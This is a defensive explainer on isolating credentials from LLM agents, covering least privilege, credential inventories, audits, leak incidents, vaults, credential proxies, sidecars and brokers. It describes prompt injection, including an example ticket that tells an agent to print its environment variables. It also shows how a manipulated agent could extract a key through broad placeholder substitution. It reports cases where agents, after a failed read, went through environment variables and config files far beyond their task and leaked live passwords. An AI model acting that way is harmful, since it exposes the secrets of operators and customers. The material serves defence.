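# Keeping credentials away from LLM agents: isolation, revocation and containment of side effects

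## What credentials do and how agents come to hold them

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a computer service that the caller may act. Programs have long used credentials to call one another. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, choosing actions on outside systems until it has completed a task. Like other programs, it needs credentials because services don't accept every request from an anonymous caller. A payments company, for example, will not move money for one. But an agent can leak or misuse its credentials. Operators try to prevent this by keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them and by limiting what each one permits. If something goes wrong anyway, they cancel the credential and try to undo what the agent changed.

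### One refund, step by step

An LLM support agent at an online shop, for example, reads customers' tickets, issues refunds through a payments API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs), updates customer records and sends email. A customer writes that a $10 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The program that runs the loop, called the harness, fetches the ticket and sends it to the model with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model cannot look anything up or pay anyone by itself. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request is called a tool call, and the support agent's first one asks for the customer's record. The harness queries the database and adds the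 record, including the ID of the original charge, to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

The next tool call names the refund tool and gives the charge ID and the amount. The harness turns this into a web request to Stripe, a large payments company. Stripe's reference page *Create a refund* shows that the request needs only the account's secret key and the charge ID. Stripe returns a record of the refund with its own ID, the amount and the currency. Two more tool calls note the refund in the customer's record and send an email.

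Many agents also write code. If a customer disputes twenty orders at once, the model might write a short script to add up the amounts, and the harness would run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited files and network access. The harness also keeps a log. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, this log is called the session. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, it holds every model call, tool call and result, and the software only adds to it.

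This one refund involves at least five credentials. Operators often store them in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

| Credential | Step that uses it | Common storage place | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | Every call to the model | Environment variable of the harness | Run models at the shop's expense |
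| Helpdesk token | Fetching the ticket | Configuration file | Read other customers' tickets |
| Database password | Reading and updating the customer's record | Connection string in a configuration file | Copy or alter customer records |
| Payments API key | Issuing the refund | Environment variable of the refund tool | Issue refunds and, with an unrestricted key, trigger payouts |
| Email token | Sending the confirmation | Token file | Write to customers in the shop's name |

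The model doesn't need to see any of these credentials for the refund to go through, since the harness or the tool can add the key to the outgoing request. Agents still come to hold them, mostly for convenience. A developer pastes a key into the model's standing instructions or a tool's configuration, or the agent's code runs on the same machine as the keys. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this last flaw in the company's first design for its hosted agents. The log, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, so code the model wrote ran beside the credentials, and an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them.

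Agents can also get credentials through skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 of them. Many agent frameworks run a skill directly on the user's machine, where it inherits all the privileges of the host program, including access to key files and environment variables, even though nobody granted it any particular credential. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Some scripts print a key during debugging, and the framework copies printed output into the model's context. Such output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues the paper found in skills whose developers were careless rather than malicious.

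### Keys, tokens and identities

Credentials differ in how they prove the caller's right to act and in how much they permit. An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account and a program sends with each request. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, anyone with a Stripe secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges and reading customer data. A restricted key has read, write or no access to each type of resource, with no access as the default. Stripe recommends restricted keys over secret keys, especially for AI agents.

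*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problem OAuth tokens were meant to solve. Outside applications used to store the user's own password, which gave them far more access than they needed. The user could shut one out only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. Under OAuth, the user approves a request and an authorization server issues the application a separate access token with its own limits. The owner of the shop's mailbox can let the support agent's software send mail without giving it the mailbox password. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens when old ones expire.

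An SSH key (from Secure Shell, a protocol for logging in to remote machines) has a private half and a public half. The user keeps the private half and uses it to sign a challenge, and the remote machine checks the signature with the public half. Developers' agents often find these keys in the home directory, since programmers use them to publish code. A cloud identity may involve no stored secret. The cloud provider assigns an identity to a virtual machine, and any program on that machine, including code an agent has just written, can request a temporary token from a metadata service at a fixed internal address.

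Most of these are bearer tokens or behave like them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy in a log file therefore works as well as the original. SSH is stricter, because the private key never crosses the network, but a thief who copies the key file can still log in unless a passphrase protects it.

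Scope and expiry limit the damage. Scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential permits, and expiry is the time after which the service rejects it. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a service returns one error for an expired or revoked token and another for a valid token with insufficient scope, so an operator can tell from the logs which limit stopped a request. Their sample token lasts 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, and anyone who steals the refresh token may be able to obtain new access tokens for much longer. Stripe also supports expiry for restricted keys, along with scheduled rotation and lists of permitted network addresses. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft in September 2026, would replace both 2012 OAuth standards.

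A credential usually permits more than the task requires. For example, an agent handling one customer's ticket with a key that permits refunds can refund any charge in the merchant's account.

### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Web shops issued refunds automatically long before language models, using the same kinds of keys. A programmer fixed the steps in advance, and the ticket was data that passed through them. An agent instead decides its workflow as it runs, depending on the task and on what it has read, a difference that *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies as central. The support agent reads whatever a stranger types into a ticket form, so that text can influence the steps it takes.

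This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. An attacker with no account on the shop's systems could submit a ticket containing an ordinary complaint followed by an instruction to list the agent's environment variables in the reply.

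The weakness is hard to fix because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. They can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data.

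Agents also retain what they read. The harness normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model at each step, so a key that appears once in a tool's output is included in every later call, and the log keeps a copy. Some agents also have memory that persists across sessions, and a key stored there could reappear weeks later while the agent is helping a different customer.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

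Two older ideas from computer security explain much of what operators now do about this. The first is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Under this principle, the support agent's key should be able to issue refunds but not trigger payouts.

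In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company stored its billing records. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

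The support agent is in much the same position, because it takes the charge ID from the ticket and uses the shop's key to authorise the refund. If a customer names a charge that does not qualify for a refund or belongs to somebody else, the payments service receives a valid key and issues the refund. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies one object and authorises its use. The user would have given the compiler the right to write one file and no other.

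Least privilege alone does not solve this problem, because the support agent needs permission to issue refunds, and a cleverly worded ticket can influence how it uses that permission. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary code, whose rules injected text cannot change.

### From a pasted key to a lasting breach

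In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a credential failure as a chain of five stages. They ask which stages disappear if a trusted component outside the agent adds the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it.

| Stage | What happens in the support agent | If the agent never holds the secret |
|---|---|---|
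| Introduction | A developer pastes the payments key into the agent's instructions | Gone |
| Propagation | The context, logs and memory each gain a copy of the key | Gone |
| Trigger | A malicious ticket, or a plain model error, leads to disclosure or misuse | Disclosure of the key fails; misuse remains possible |
| Execution | The service accepts the key and carries out an unwanted refund | Remains |
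| Persistence | Someone replays a long-lived key from outside the agent | Remains while the key is valid, though fewer copies exist |

The argument for the first two rows is strong, since a log cannot contain a string that never reaches it. It holds only if the separation is real, which Kenney and colleagues tested with sixteen probes of their own company's product. For the later stages they offer expert ratings of risk, calculated as likelihood times impact, with a maximum of 25. A secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4 once the credential is kept outside the agent. Indirect prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, because the attack works on the agent's choice of action, and an over-privileged connection falls from 20 to 15. These ratings are the opinions of people with a product to sell, but their ordering does not favour the product, and it makes sense because the service will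 accept a permitted request whether or not the agent can see the key.

Persistence is the least clear case. Kenney and colleagues say that hiding the secret does not address it, yet they lower their rating for token replay from 20 to 8. Both can be right, because an agent that never held the key cannot leak it, but the key may still leak from somewhere else. They cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, it disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to its users' stored secrets, and it advised those affected to replace them.

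Replacing a key disrupts work that depends on it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting someone finish with a file after its owner withdraws access may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. Withdrawing a key also does not recover the money from a refund that has already gone out.

Anyone who runs the support agent or judges whether it is safe can therefore ask three questions in order. Can the agent read the secret? What can it do with the access the secret provides? Can the operator revoke that access and undo the results of using it?

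## Finding and removing the credentials an agent can already read

An operator has to search every place an agent can reach to learn whether it can read a secret, because the list of keys that somebody meant to give it is rarely complete. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that a carefully scoped identity covers only part of an agent's reach, because the agent can also use any key it finds in an environment file, a log or a command-line session. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an early deployment by HYPR, a security vendor. An engineer was doing design work with an agent on a laptop already signed in to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. When the agent needed details about the company's AWS environment, it used the engineer's login.

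### Where to look

The operator should run the search under the agent's own user account, in the same container and with the same directories attached. Code connected to the agent may run in several places, so the search has to cover the sandbox, the harness and any MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools.)

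The operator should search for credentials with an ordinary script, because asking the agent to list them would copy them into its context and the log. The inventory should record only each credential's location and a short fingerprint computed from the credential, so that the operator can recognise other copies.

| Place | What to check | What may be there |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Every running process, not only the login shell | Keys given to the harness, which the programs it starts normally inherit |
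| `.env` files and dotfiles (hidden configuration files) | Working folder, its parent folders, home directory | Database passwords, cloud keys, publishing tokens |
| Command-line tool logins | Saved sessions for cloud services, GitHub and package registries | A developer's full access |
| MCP configuration | Server settings and launch commands | API keys in plain text |
| Git remotes | The stored address of each repository's server | An access token inside the address |
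| Shell history | Saved commands of every user the agent can read | Passwords that someone typed into a command |
| Logs | Tool output, error reports, copies held by the model provider | Keys that a tool printed |
| Agent memory and settings | Saved notes, transcripts, lists of approved commands | Keys from earlier sessions |
| Cloud metadata address | Whether a request to 169.254.169.254 gets an answer | A temporary token for the machine's cloud identity |

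Git remotes can contain credentials that are easy to overlook, so Aident's *Grok Build Uploaded Your Repository* warns against pasting remotes into a public ticket. MCP configuration is also likely to contain credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth.

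Scanning tools speed up the search. The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) uses more than forty patterns to find known formats of keys, tokens and database connection strings. It rejects strings with too little randomness to be real keys, though such a filter may also discard a weak password that looks like an ordinary word. It gives less weight to matches in test and example files. It also reads nine MCP configuration formats as structured data, which general code scanners treat as opaque text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that agents can leak a key in temporary output that is never saved to a file for a scanner to examine, so someone should also watch what the tools print during a normal task.

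### What to record

For each credential, the operator records the service that accepts it, its owner, its scope, its expiry, the programs that use it and how to rotate it (replace it with a new one and disable the old one). The owner should be a person who can approve the replacement. The operator should take the scope from the service's own settings page, because a key named "refunds" may permit much more than refunds. The list of programs shows what will break when the key changes.

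For the support agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Credential | Found in | Owner | Scope and expiry | Used by | How to rotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | Harness environment, inherited by the sandbox | Platform lead | All models; no expiry | Harness | Issue new key, restart harness, delete old key |
| Helpdesk token | Configuration file, one debug log | Support manager | Read all tickets; one year | Ticket tool | Issue new token in helpdesk settings |
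| Database password | `.env` in working folder, shell history | Database administrator | Read and write all customer tables; no expiry | Record tool, nightly sales report | Change password, update both programs |
| Payments API key | Refund tool's environment, MCP configuration | Finance lead | Refunds and payouts; no expiry | Refund tool | Create a restricted key, switch over, delete old key |
| Email token | Token file | Support manager | Send mail; one hour, with a refresh token | Email tool | Withdraw the grant and approve a new one |
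| GitHub token | Git remote | Developer who has left | All of that developer's repositories; no expiry | Nobody | Delete |
| Machine's cloud identity | Metadata address | Platform lead | Read all file storage; token renews on request | Backup job | No stored secret; narrow the identity's permissions |

The refund used only the first five. Nobody planned for the agent to have the GitHub token or the cloud identity. The GitHub token can be removed immediately because no program depends on it. The database password needs more care because changing it without warning would stop the nightly report.

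### What audits have found

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company's audit of its own nine agents on 11 March 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that keeps credentials in the configuration file `openclaw.json` and in `.env` files. The auditor was also an AI agent and could log in to all nine machines. It searched shell startup files, shell history, `openclaw.json`, `.env` files and the agents' working folders for secrets. It also checked who could read the files that held them and compared security settings across the machines.

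| Finding | Severity | Machine | What the audit found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | High | Galadriel | Twelve credentials in `.bashrc`, a shell startup file, including a GitHub token | Fixed |
| H2 | High | Galadriel | `openclaw.json` readable by every user on the machine | Fixed |
| H3 | High | Boromir | The same fault | Fixed |
| H4 | High | Gandalf | Key for AWS's model service in `.bashrc` | Fixed |
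| M1–M4 | Medium | Gandalf, Boromir | `.env` files scattered through working folders | Open |

The other six machines had nothing above low severity. The company fixed the four serious findings the same day by deleting the lines from `.bashrc`, after saving backups, and making the configuration files readable only by their owner. Those fixes keep the keys from other users of the machine, but not from the agent if it runs as the owner, and OpenClaw has to read its own configuration. Maiti's comparison of the machine images still lists `.env` files as the credential store on the hardened machines, and only the planned move to a credential proxy would put the keys out of the agent's reach. The backups would also still contain the deleted keys, and Maiti doesn't mention rotating them.

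The auditing agent was also a risk because it could log in to every machine. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests that future designs might use a scanner that is not an agent.

Broader figures come mostly from companies that sell secret detection and so have a reason to present the problem as large. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits rose by 43% over the same period, so leaks per commit fell slightly. Of the commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 3.2% contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the difference simply on the tool, because developers still decide what to accept and publish. The difference may also reflect the kinds of projects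 people use the tool for.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. More of them may work, since GitGuardian cannot verify every type of secret automatically. It puts much of the blame on popular setup guides, which tell users to paste keys into configuration files or launch commands.

GitGuardian also analysed data from 6,943 machines that a malicious software package had compromised. The machines held 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about nine copies each. An operator who finds a key in one file should expect to find it in others. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. Agents now work on such servers too. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent in a project's build process, could expose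 the build's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

When a Claude Code user approves a command and selects "Yes, and don't ask again", the program can save the exact command, including any password in it, in a project settings file. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Apiiro, another security company, found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub, 1,122 of which contained at least one secret. Those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Older versions of the files, shared settings and saved chat transcripts brought the total to 2,539. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

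About 1% of the files held a secret, but the risk grows with use. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 published software packages that found the same file in 428 of them, with live credentials in 33 copies. Ordinary scanners often missed these because the keys were in saved commands, in a file that established checks did not cover.

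### Two leaks by ordinary error

An agent can expose a secret even when no attacker has manipulated it. Udinmwen (2026) reported such a case in *'I leaked secrets'* in November 2026. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, then read the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant admitted this when questioned, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and a log of the files it opened would be better.

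*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a test in which something similar happened. A user asked an agent for one value from a file that the agent had no permission to read. When the read failed, the agent explored the machine and printed all its environment variables, which included both the value and an API key. In each case the agent was trying to finish a harmless task and, after hitting an obstacle, read far more than the task required. The support agent could do the same if a database query failed and it went looking for the connection settings.

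A coding agent at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, leaked a credential that exposed customers' prompts. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had kept samples of the prompts for testing in a private repository on Hugging Face. While working on *xorl*, a public code project, the agent committed a credential that opened this repository. Automated scanning detected the mistake and the company reverted the commit, but by then someone had copied the credential and used it to download the samples. Together AI's statement of 21 November, *Security event* (2026), notified customers that the incident involved some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July.

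The intruder then searched the prompts for more credentials and tested those they found. Five were decoys that Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, had planted in prompts as an experiment. Together AI was still reviewing whether the samples had contained real credentials. It has since moved to narrower or short-lived credentials, and to access without stored keys where services support it. It also now checks every proposed code change for secrets, keeps no prompts from new accounts by default, and has changed its rules for using coding agents.

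The scanner worked, but it found the credential only after publication. Faisal's account doesn't explain why an agent writing public code could read the key to a store of customer data. Removing that access beforehand would have prevented the leak. In light of this case, the operator should also record in the support agent's inventory what the model provider keeps and for how long, because customers sometimes paste passwords into tickets and the harness sends those tickets to the provider.

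### Why instructions and ignore files leave the access in place

The easiest response is to tell the agent not to read secrets. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls this instruction a preference rather than enforcement. The agent can still read the files that contain them, and a prompt injection may override the instruction.

Even if a model follows an instruction not to read a file, the harness can send the file by itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes an analysis of Grok Build, a coding agent from the AI company xAI. The analyst told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files. The program still uploaded the entire repository, including its history, and the analyst recovered from the upload a file the agent had been told not to open.

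A `.gitignore` file lists files that git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, should leave out of new commits. Any program can still read the listed files, and git continues to track any that were committed earlier. Claude Code tries to keep its settings file out of commits by adding it to the user's personal ignore list, but The Hacker News explains that this list applies on only one computer and isn't shared with the project. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed the settings file.

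Rules in the harness are stronger because ordinary code applies them, but each rule covers only some of the ways an agent can read a credential. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a Claude Code rule that denies reading a file applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands the program recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a script that opens the file directly. A separate sandbox setting hides credentials from shell commands and the programs they start. It does not cover the built-in file tools or local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. An operator who relies on these rules needs both the deny rule and the sandbox setting, and still has to account for the MCP servers.

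### What takes the access away

Deletion is the surest method for a credential that no program needs, but it has to reach every copy, including backups, git history and other people's forks of a repository. Apiiro found 734 secrets that survived only in older versions of the settings file, usually because someone had deleted the current one. It advises rotating first and cleaning up afterwards, since nobody can recall a copy that a stranger has already made. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agent skills, where forks kept secrets in circulation after the original developers had removed them.

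A separate user account helps protect credentials that other people or programs still need on the same machine. The agent runs under an account that owns only its working folder, and the operating system blocks it from reading other users' private files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that without this separation, a process outside the sandbox that runs under a person's account can read any file that person can. The agent should also have its own accounts at outside services, so that it never uses an engineer's login.

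Separate accounts leave at least one gap. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents ran as a low-privilege user, and none of them read the hidden test files. In three runs, however, an agent listed the running processes, and the commands that had started them revealed details of the experiment. Linux shows these commands to every user by default. An agent can therefore read a key in an MCP server's launch command even if it cannot open any of the server's files.

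Containers can limit access more strictly because they expose only the directories that the operator mounts. If the home directory is not mounted, no command inside the container can read the SSH keys and saved logins in that directory. The harness must also run its file tools inside the container. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a sandbox wrapping only the programs the harness launches does not restrict reading, searching and uploading tools that run in the harness process.

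SSH keys and cloud logins are stored in standard places, and hiding them rarely disrupts ordinary work. A project's own `.env` file is harder to hide, because the program under development may need it to run. The operator can leave a template in the folder that lists the variable names without their values, and give the agent test credentials that don't provide access to anything important.

Deleting files doesn't stop a program from using a cloud identity, because the metadata service issues a new token whenever a program requests one. The operator can block the sandbox's access to the metadata address with a firewall rule, or remove the identity from the machine if no other program uses it. In Maiti's target design, network rules limit the development and operations agents to a short list of outside services that does not include the metadata address. The audit agents' list includes it,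 so the agents with the widest access to the fleet can also request cloud tokens.

For the support agent, the shop can delete the GitHub token and block the sandbox from reaching the metadata address, which the backup job still uses elsewhere. It can also move the `.env` file out of the working folder, rotate the passwords in the shell history and the debug log before clearing them from both, and stop the harness passing its environment to the scripts that the model writes. The sandbox then holds none of the seven credentials. But five are still in use, and the harness and its tools must be able to get them from somewhere each time a customer asks for a refund.

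## Keeping the secret in a vault or proxy outside the agent

The shop can move the support agent's five remaining credentials into a vault, a store outside the agent and its sandbox. A trusted program with access to the vault then uses them on the agent's behalf. Developers have built at least six such designs, which differ mainly in what the agent holds instead of the secret and which services each design can reach.

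### Why Anthropic moved the harness out of the container

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, released as a public beta in April 2026, began with the single-container design in which the model's code ran beside the credentials. Security was only one reason Anthropic abandoned this design. When a container failed, its session was lost. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held user data too, which effectively ruled out debugging. Customers who wanted the agent to work on systems in their own private cloud had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

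An attacker who stole tokens from the container could also start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic argues that narrowing the tokens' scope, the obvious fix, relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving. It put the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool. If the container fails, the harness passes the model an error and can start a new container. The session log is stored separately, so a replacement harness can continue from the last event. Because the model can begin before a container exists, the median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60%, and the wait in the slowest cases fell by more than 90%.

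### Access bound to a resource

A service can use a credential while it sets up the sandbox and give the agent only the result. In Managed Agents, the operator names a GitHub repository and supplies a token when creating a session. The service clones the repository into the sandbox before the agent starts, and configures git so the agent can push and pull without supplying the token. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a variation for storage folders, in which the sandbox does receive tokens, but they are meant to open only the folders the operator attached.

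This design suits resources that the operator can choose in advance. The shop could attach a folder of refund policies but not the payments API, because each ticket leads to a different charge. The agent can still do anything to the resource that the credential permits, such as pushing faulty code.

Whether code in the sandbox can read the git token depends on how the service configures git, and Anthropic's descriptions differ. In its April post, Anthropic wrote that it wires the token into the local git remote. Taken literally, this would leave the token in the clone's configuration file, where any program in the sandbox could read it. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file that appears to be Anthropic's text but comes from a third-party package, the token never enters the container, and a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left the sandbox. In June 2026, Anthropic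 also wrote that tokens for GitHub repositories are stored in a separate vault. Anthropic's official guide, *Accessing GitHub*, says that API responses never include the token, but doesn't cover whether the sandbox can read it.

Outside analyses don't settle the matter. Researchers ran commands inside a sandbox in April 2026 for Pluto Security's *inside claude managed agents*. They examined the sandbox's environment variables and network but did not report looking for a git token. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki concluded that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials, but based this on Anthropic's description.

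The agent probably can't reach the token, because the more detailed and more recent descriptions both involve a proxy. An operator can check by attaching a test repository with a low-value token, running `git remote -v`, and searching the clone's `.git/config` and git's saved credentials for the token.

### A vault behind an MCP proxy

Managed Agents uses a vault for services that the agent reaches through MCP. Suppose the shop's helpdesk offers an MCP server. The operator stores the helpdesk token in the vault with the server's address, and names the vault when creating a session. The model's request for a ticket goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the server's address to find the helpdesk token, adds it to the request and returns the ticket. Neither the sandbox nor the harness handles the helpdesk token.

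The vault can also renew OAuth tokens. Anthropic sends the refresh token only to an address that the operator set when creating the credential, and nobody can change that address later. This prevents someone with access to the vault's settings from redirecting the refresh token to their own server.

The design requires an MCP server for each service. The vault also cannot reduce what a credential permits. As hi120ki points out, a Slack token that allows both reading and writing still allows both when it is stored in the vault, so the operator has to limit its permissions when requesting it from Slack.

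Sharing is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that vaults belong to a workspace, so anyone with an API key for that workspace can use them. In hi120ki's example, Alice and Bob each store a token for Notion, a note-taking service. Bob starts a session with Alice's vault instead of his own, and the agent can then read and change Alice's notes for him, even though he never sees her token. This is the confused deputy problem again. hi120ki's remedy is to give only administrators access to the console. Other users register their own credentials on a separate page, and the system selects the vault based on who signed in.

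### A network proxy that swaps a placeholder

Many programs don't use MCP. A command-line tool typically reads a key from an environment variable and sends it in a web request. A credential proxy on the network lets such a tool run unchanged, with a placeholder where the key would be. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced this option in June 2026, and other companies offer something similar. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini. GitHub's command-line tool won't run without a token, so the agent sets the token to "dummy" and the proxy replaces it with the real one.

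When the $10 refund for the broken lamp goes through such a proxy, the refund tool runs inside the sandbox, where the variable `STRIPE_API_KEY` contains only the text `proxy-managed`.

1. The tool prepares a request to `api.stripe.com` with the charge ID, the amount and the placeholder in the `Authorization` header, the part of a web request that normally carries a credential.
2. Another environment variable, usually `HTTPS_PROXY`, directs the tool to send the request through the proxy. The proxy identifies the sandbox that sent it.
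3. HTTPS encrypts the request so that only the other end of the connection can read it. The proxy therefore answers in Stripe's place, with a certificate for `api.stripe.com` that it signed itself. The tool accepts this certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority.
4. The proxy compares the destination with its rules and finds that requests to `api.stripe.com` use the shop's payments key.
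5. It fetches the key from the vault and writes it into the header over the placeholder.
6. It opens its own encrypted connection to Stripe and forwards the request. Stripe sees a valid key and issues the refund.
7. The proxy searches the response for the key, in case an error message repeats the request's headers, and masks any copy it finds.
8. It logs the time, session, destination, rule and outcome, but not the key, and returns the response to the tool.

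The host match in step 4 determines where the key can go. OpenAI uses two lists for its hosted agents, one of hosts the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive the secret. The shop's agent could then read a courier's public website without the proxy sending the payments key there. Anthropic also offers a setting that makes the proxy add the secret for any host the sandbox may contact. With that setting, only the sandbox's network policy prevents the proxy from sending the key to an attacker's server.

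The replacement in step 5 should cover as little of the request as possible. Docker's *Credentials* describes an earlier version of Docker's agent sandbox that replaced the placeholder anywhere in traffic to the chosen domain. The current version, described in Docker's *Manage credentials*, replaces it only in named headers. Broad replacement works with more services, but it also gives the agent a way to read the key. A manipulated agent could write the placeholder in a note attached to a refund. The proxy would replace it with the real key, Stripe would save the note, and the agent could ask to see it. The only remaining protection would be removing the key from the response.

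That cleaning is imperfect. Docker's proxy recognises a custom secret in its original form and in three common encodings, but it can miss one that a service has split across several fields. It also does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for live connections. If a response arrives in an encoding the proxy cannot check, the sandbox gets an error instead. By then Stripe may already have issued the refund, so the agent must not assume the refund failed.

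The proxy can read everything that passes through it, including customers' names and messages. It also adds a short delay to each request. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* recommends placing the proxy close to the agent, because an agent may make hundreds of requests in sequence.

### A sidecar beside the agent

A sidecar is a helper container that runs next to the main one and shares its local network address. In Maiti's planned design for the healthcare agents, each agent has its own sidecar, which holds all the agent's keys. To call the model, the agent sends a request to port 8443 on its own machine. The sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. It also limits how often the agent can call, which destinations it can reach and how much data it can send.

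An attacker who takes over the agent can use the sidecar but doesn't get the keys. The agent contacts the sidecar at its own address, so the sidecar doesn't need to imitate Stripe with its own certificate. However, the operator has to configure every tool to use that address and has to run an extra container for each agent.

Keeping the keys in a separate container also leaves some risk, because containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Infisical warns that a single kernel flaw could therefore expose the keys. Maiti's design reduces this risk with gVisor, a program that intercepts the agent's requests to the kernel. This adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when opening a connection, while a response from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

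### A broker that performs the operation

A network proxy or sidecar adds the key to a request that the agent has written. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent less freedom. The agent describes an operation, and an outside broker checks it and carries it out.

To issue a refund, the support agent would register with the broker, which identifies the calling process through the operating system. The agent would then ask for a capability that covers one kind of request, such as a refund sent to Stripe with a charge ID and an amount. A policy engine can grant the capability, refuse it or require further approval. If it is granted, the agent receives a handle that works only in its session and uses it to submit the refund details. The broker checks the request's destination, size and structure before adding the key. It also rejects repeated messages and records each decision in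 a log designed to reveal later changes.

For SSH, the broker runs an approved command on a named machine after checking that machine's identity. The agent gets the output but does not get an SSH connection to the machine.

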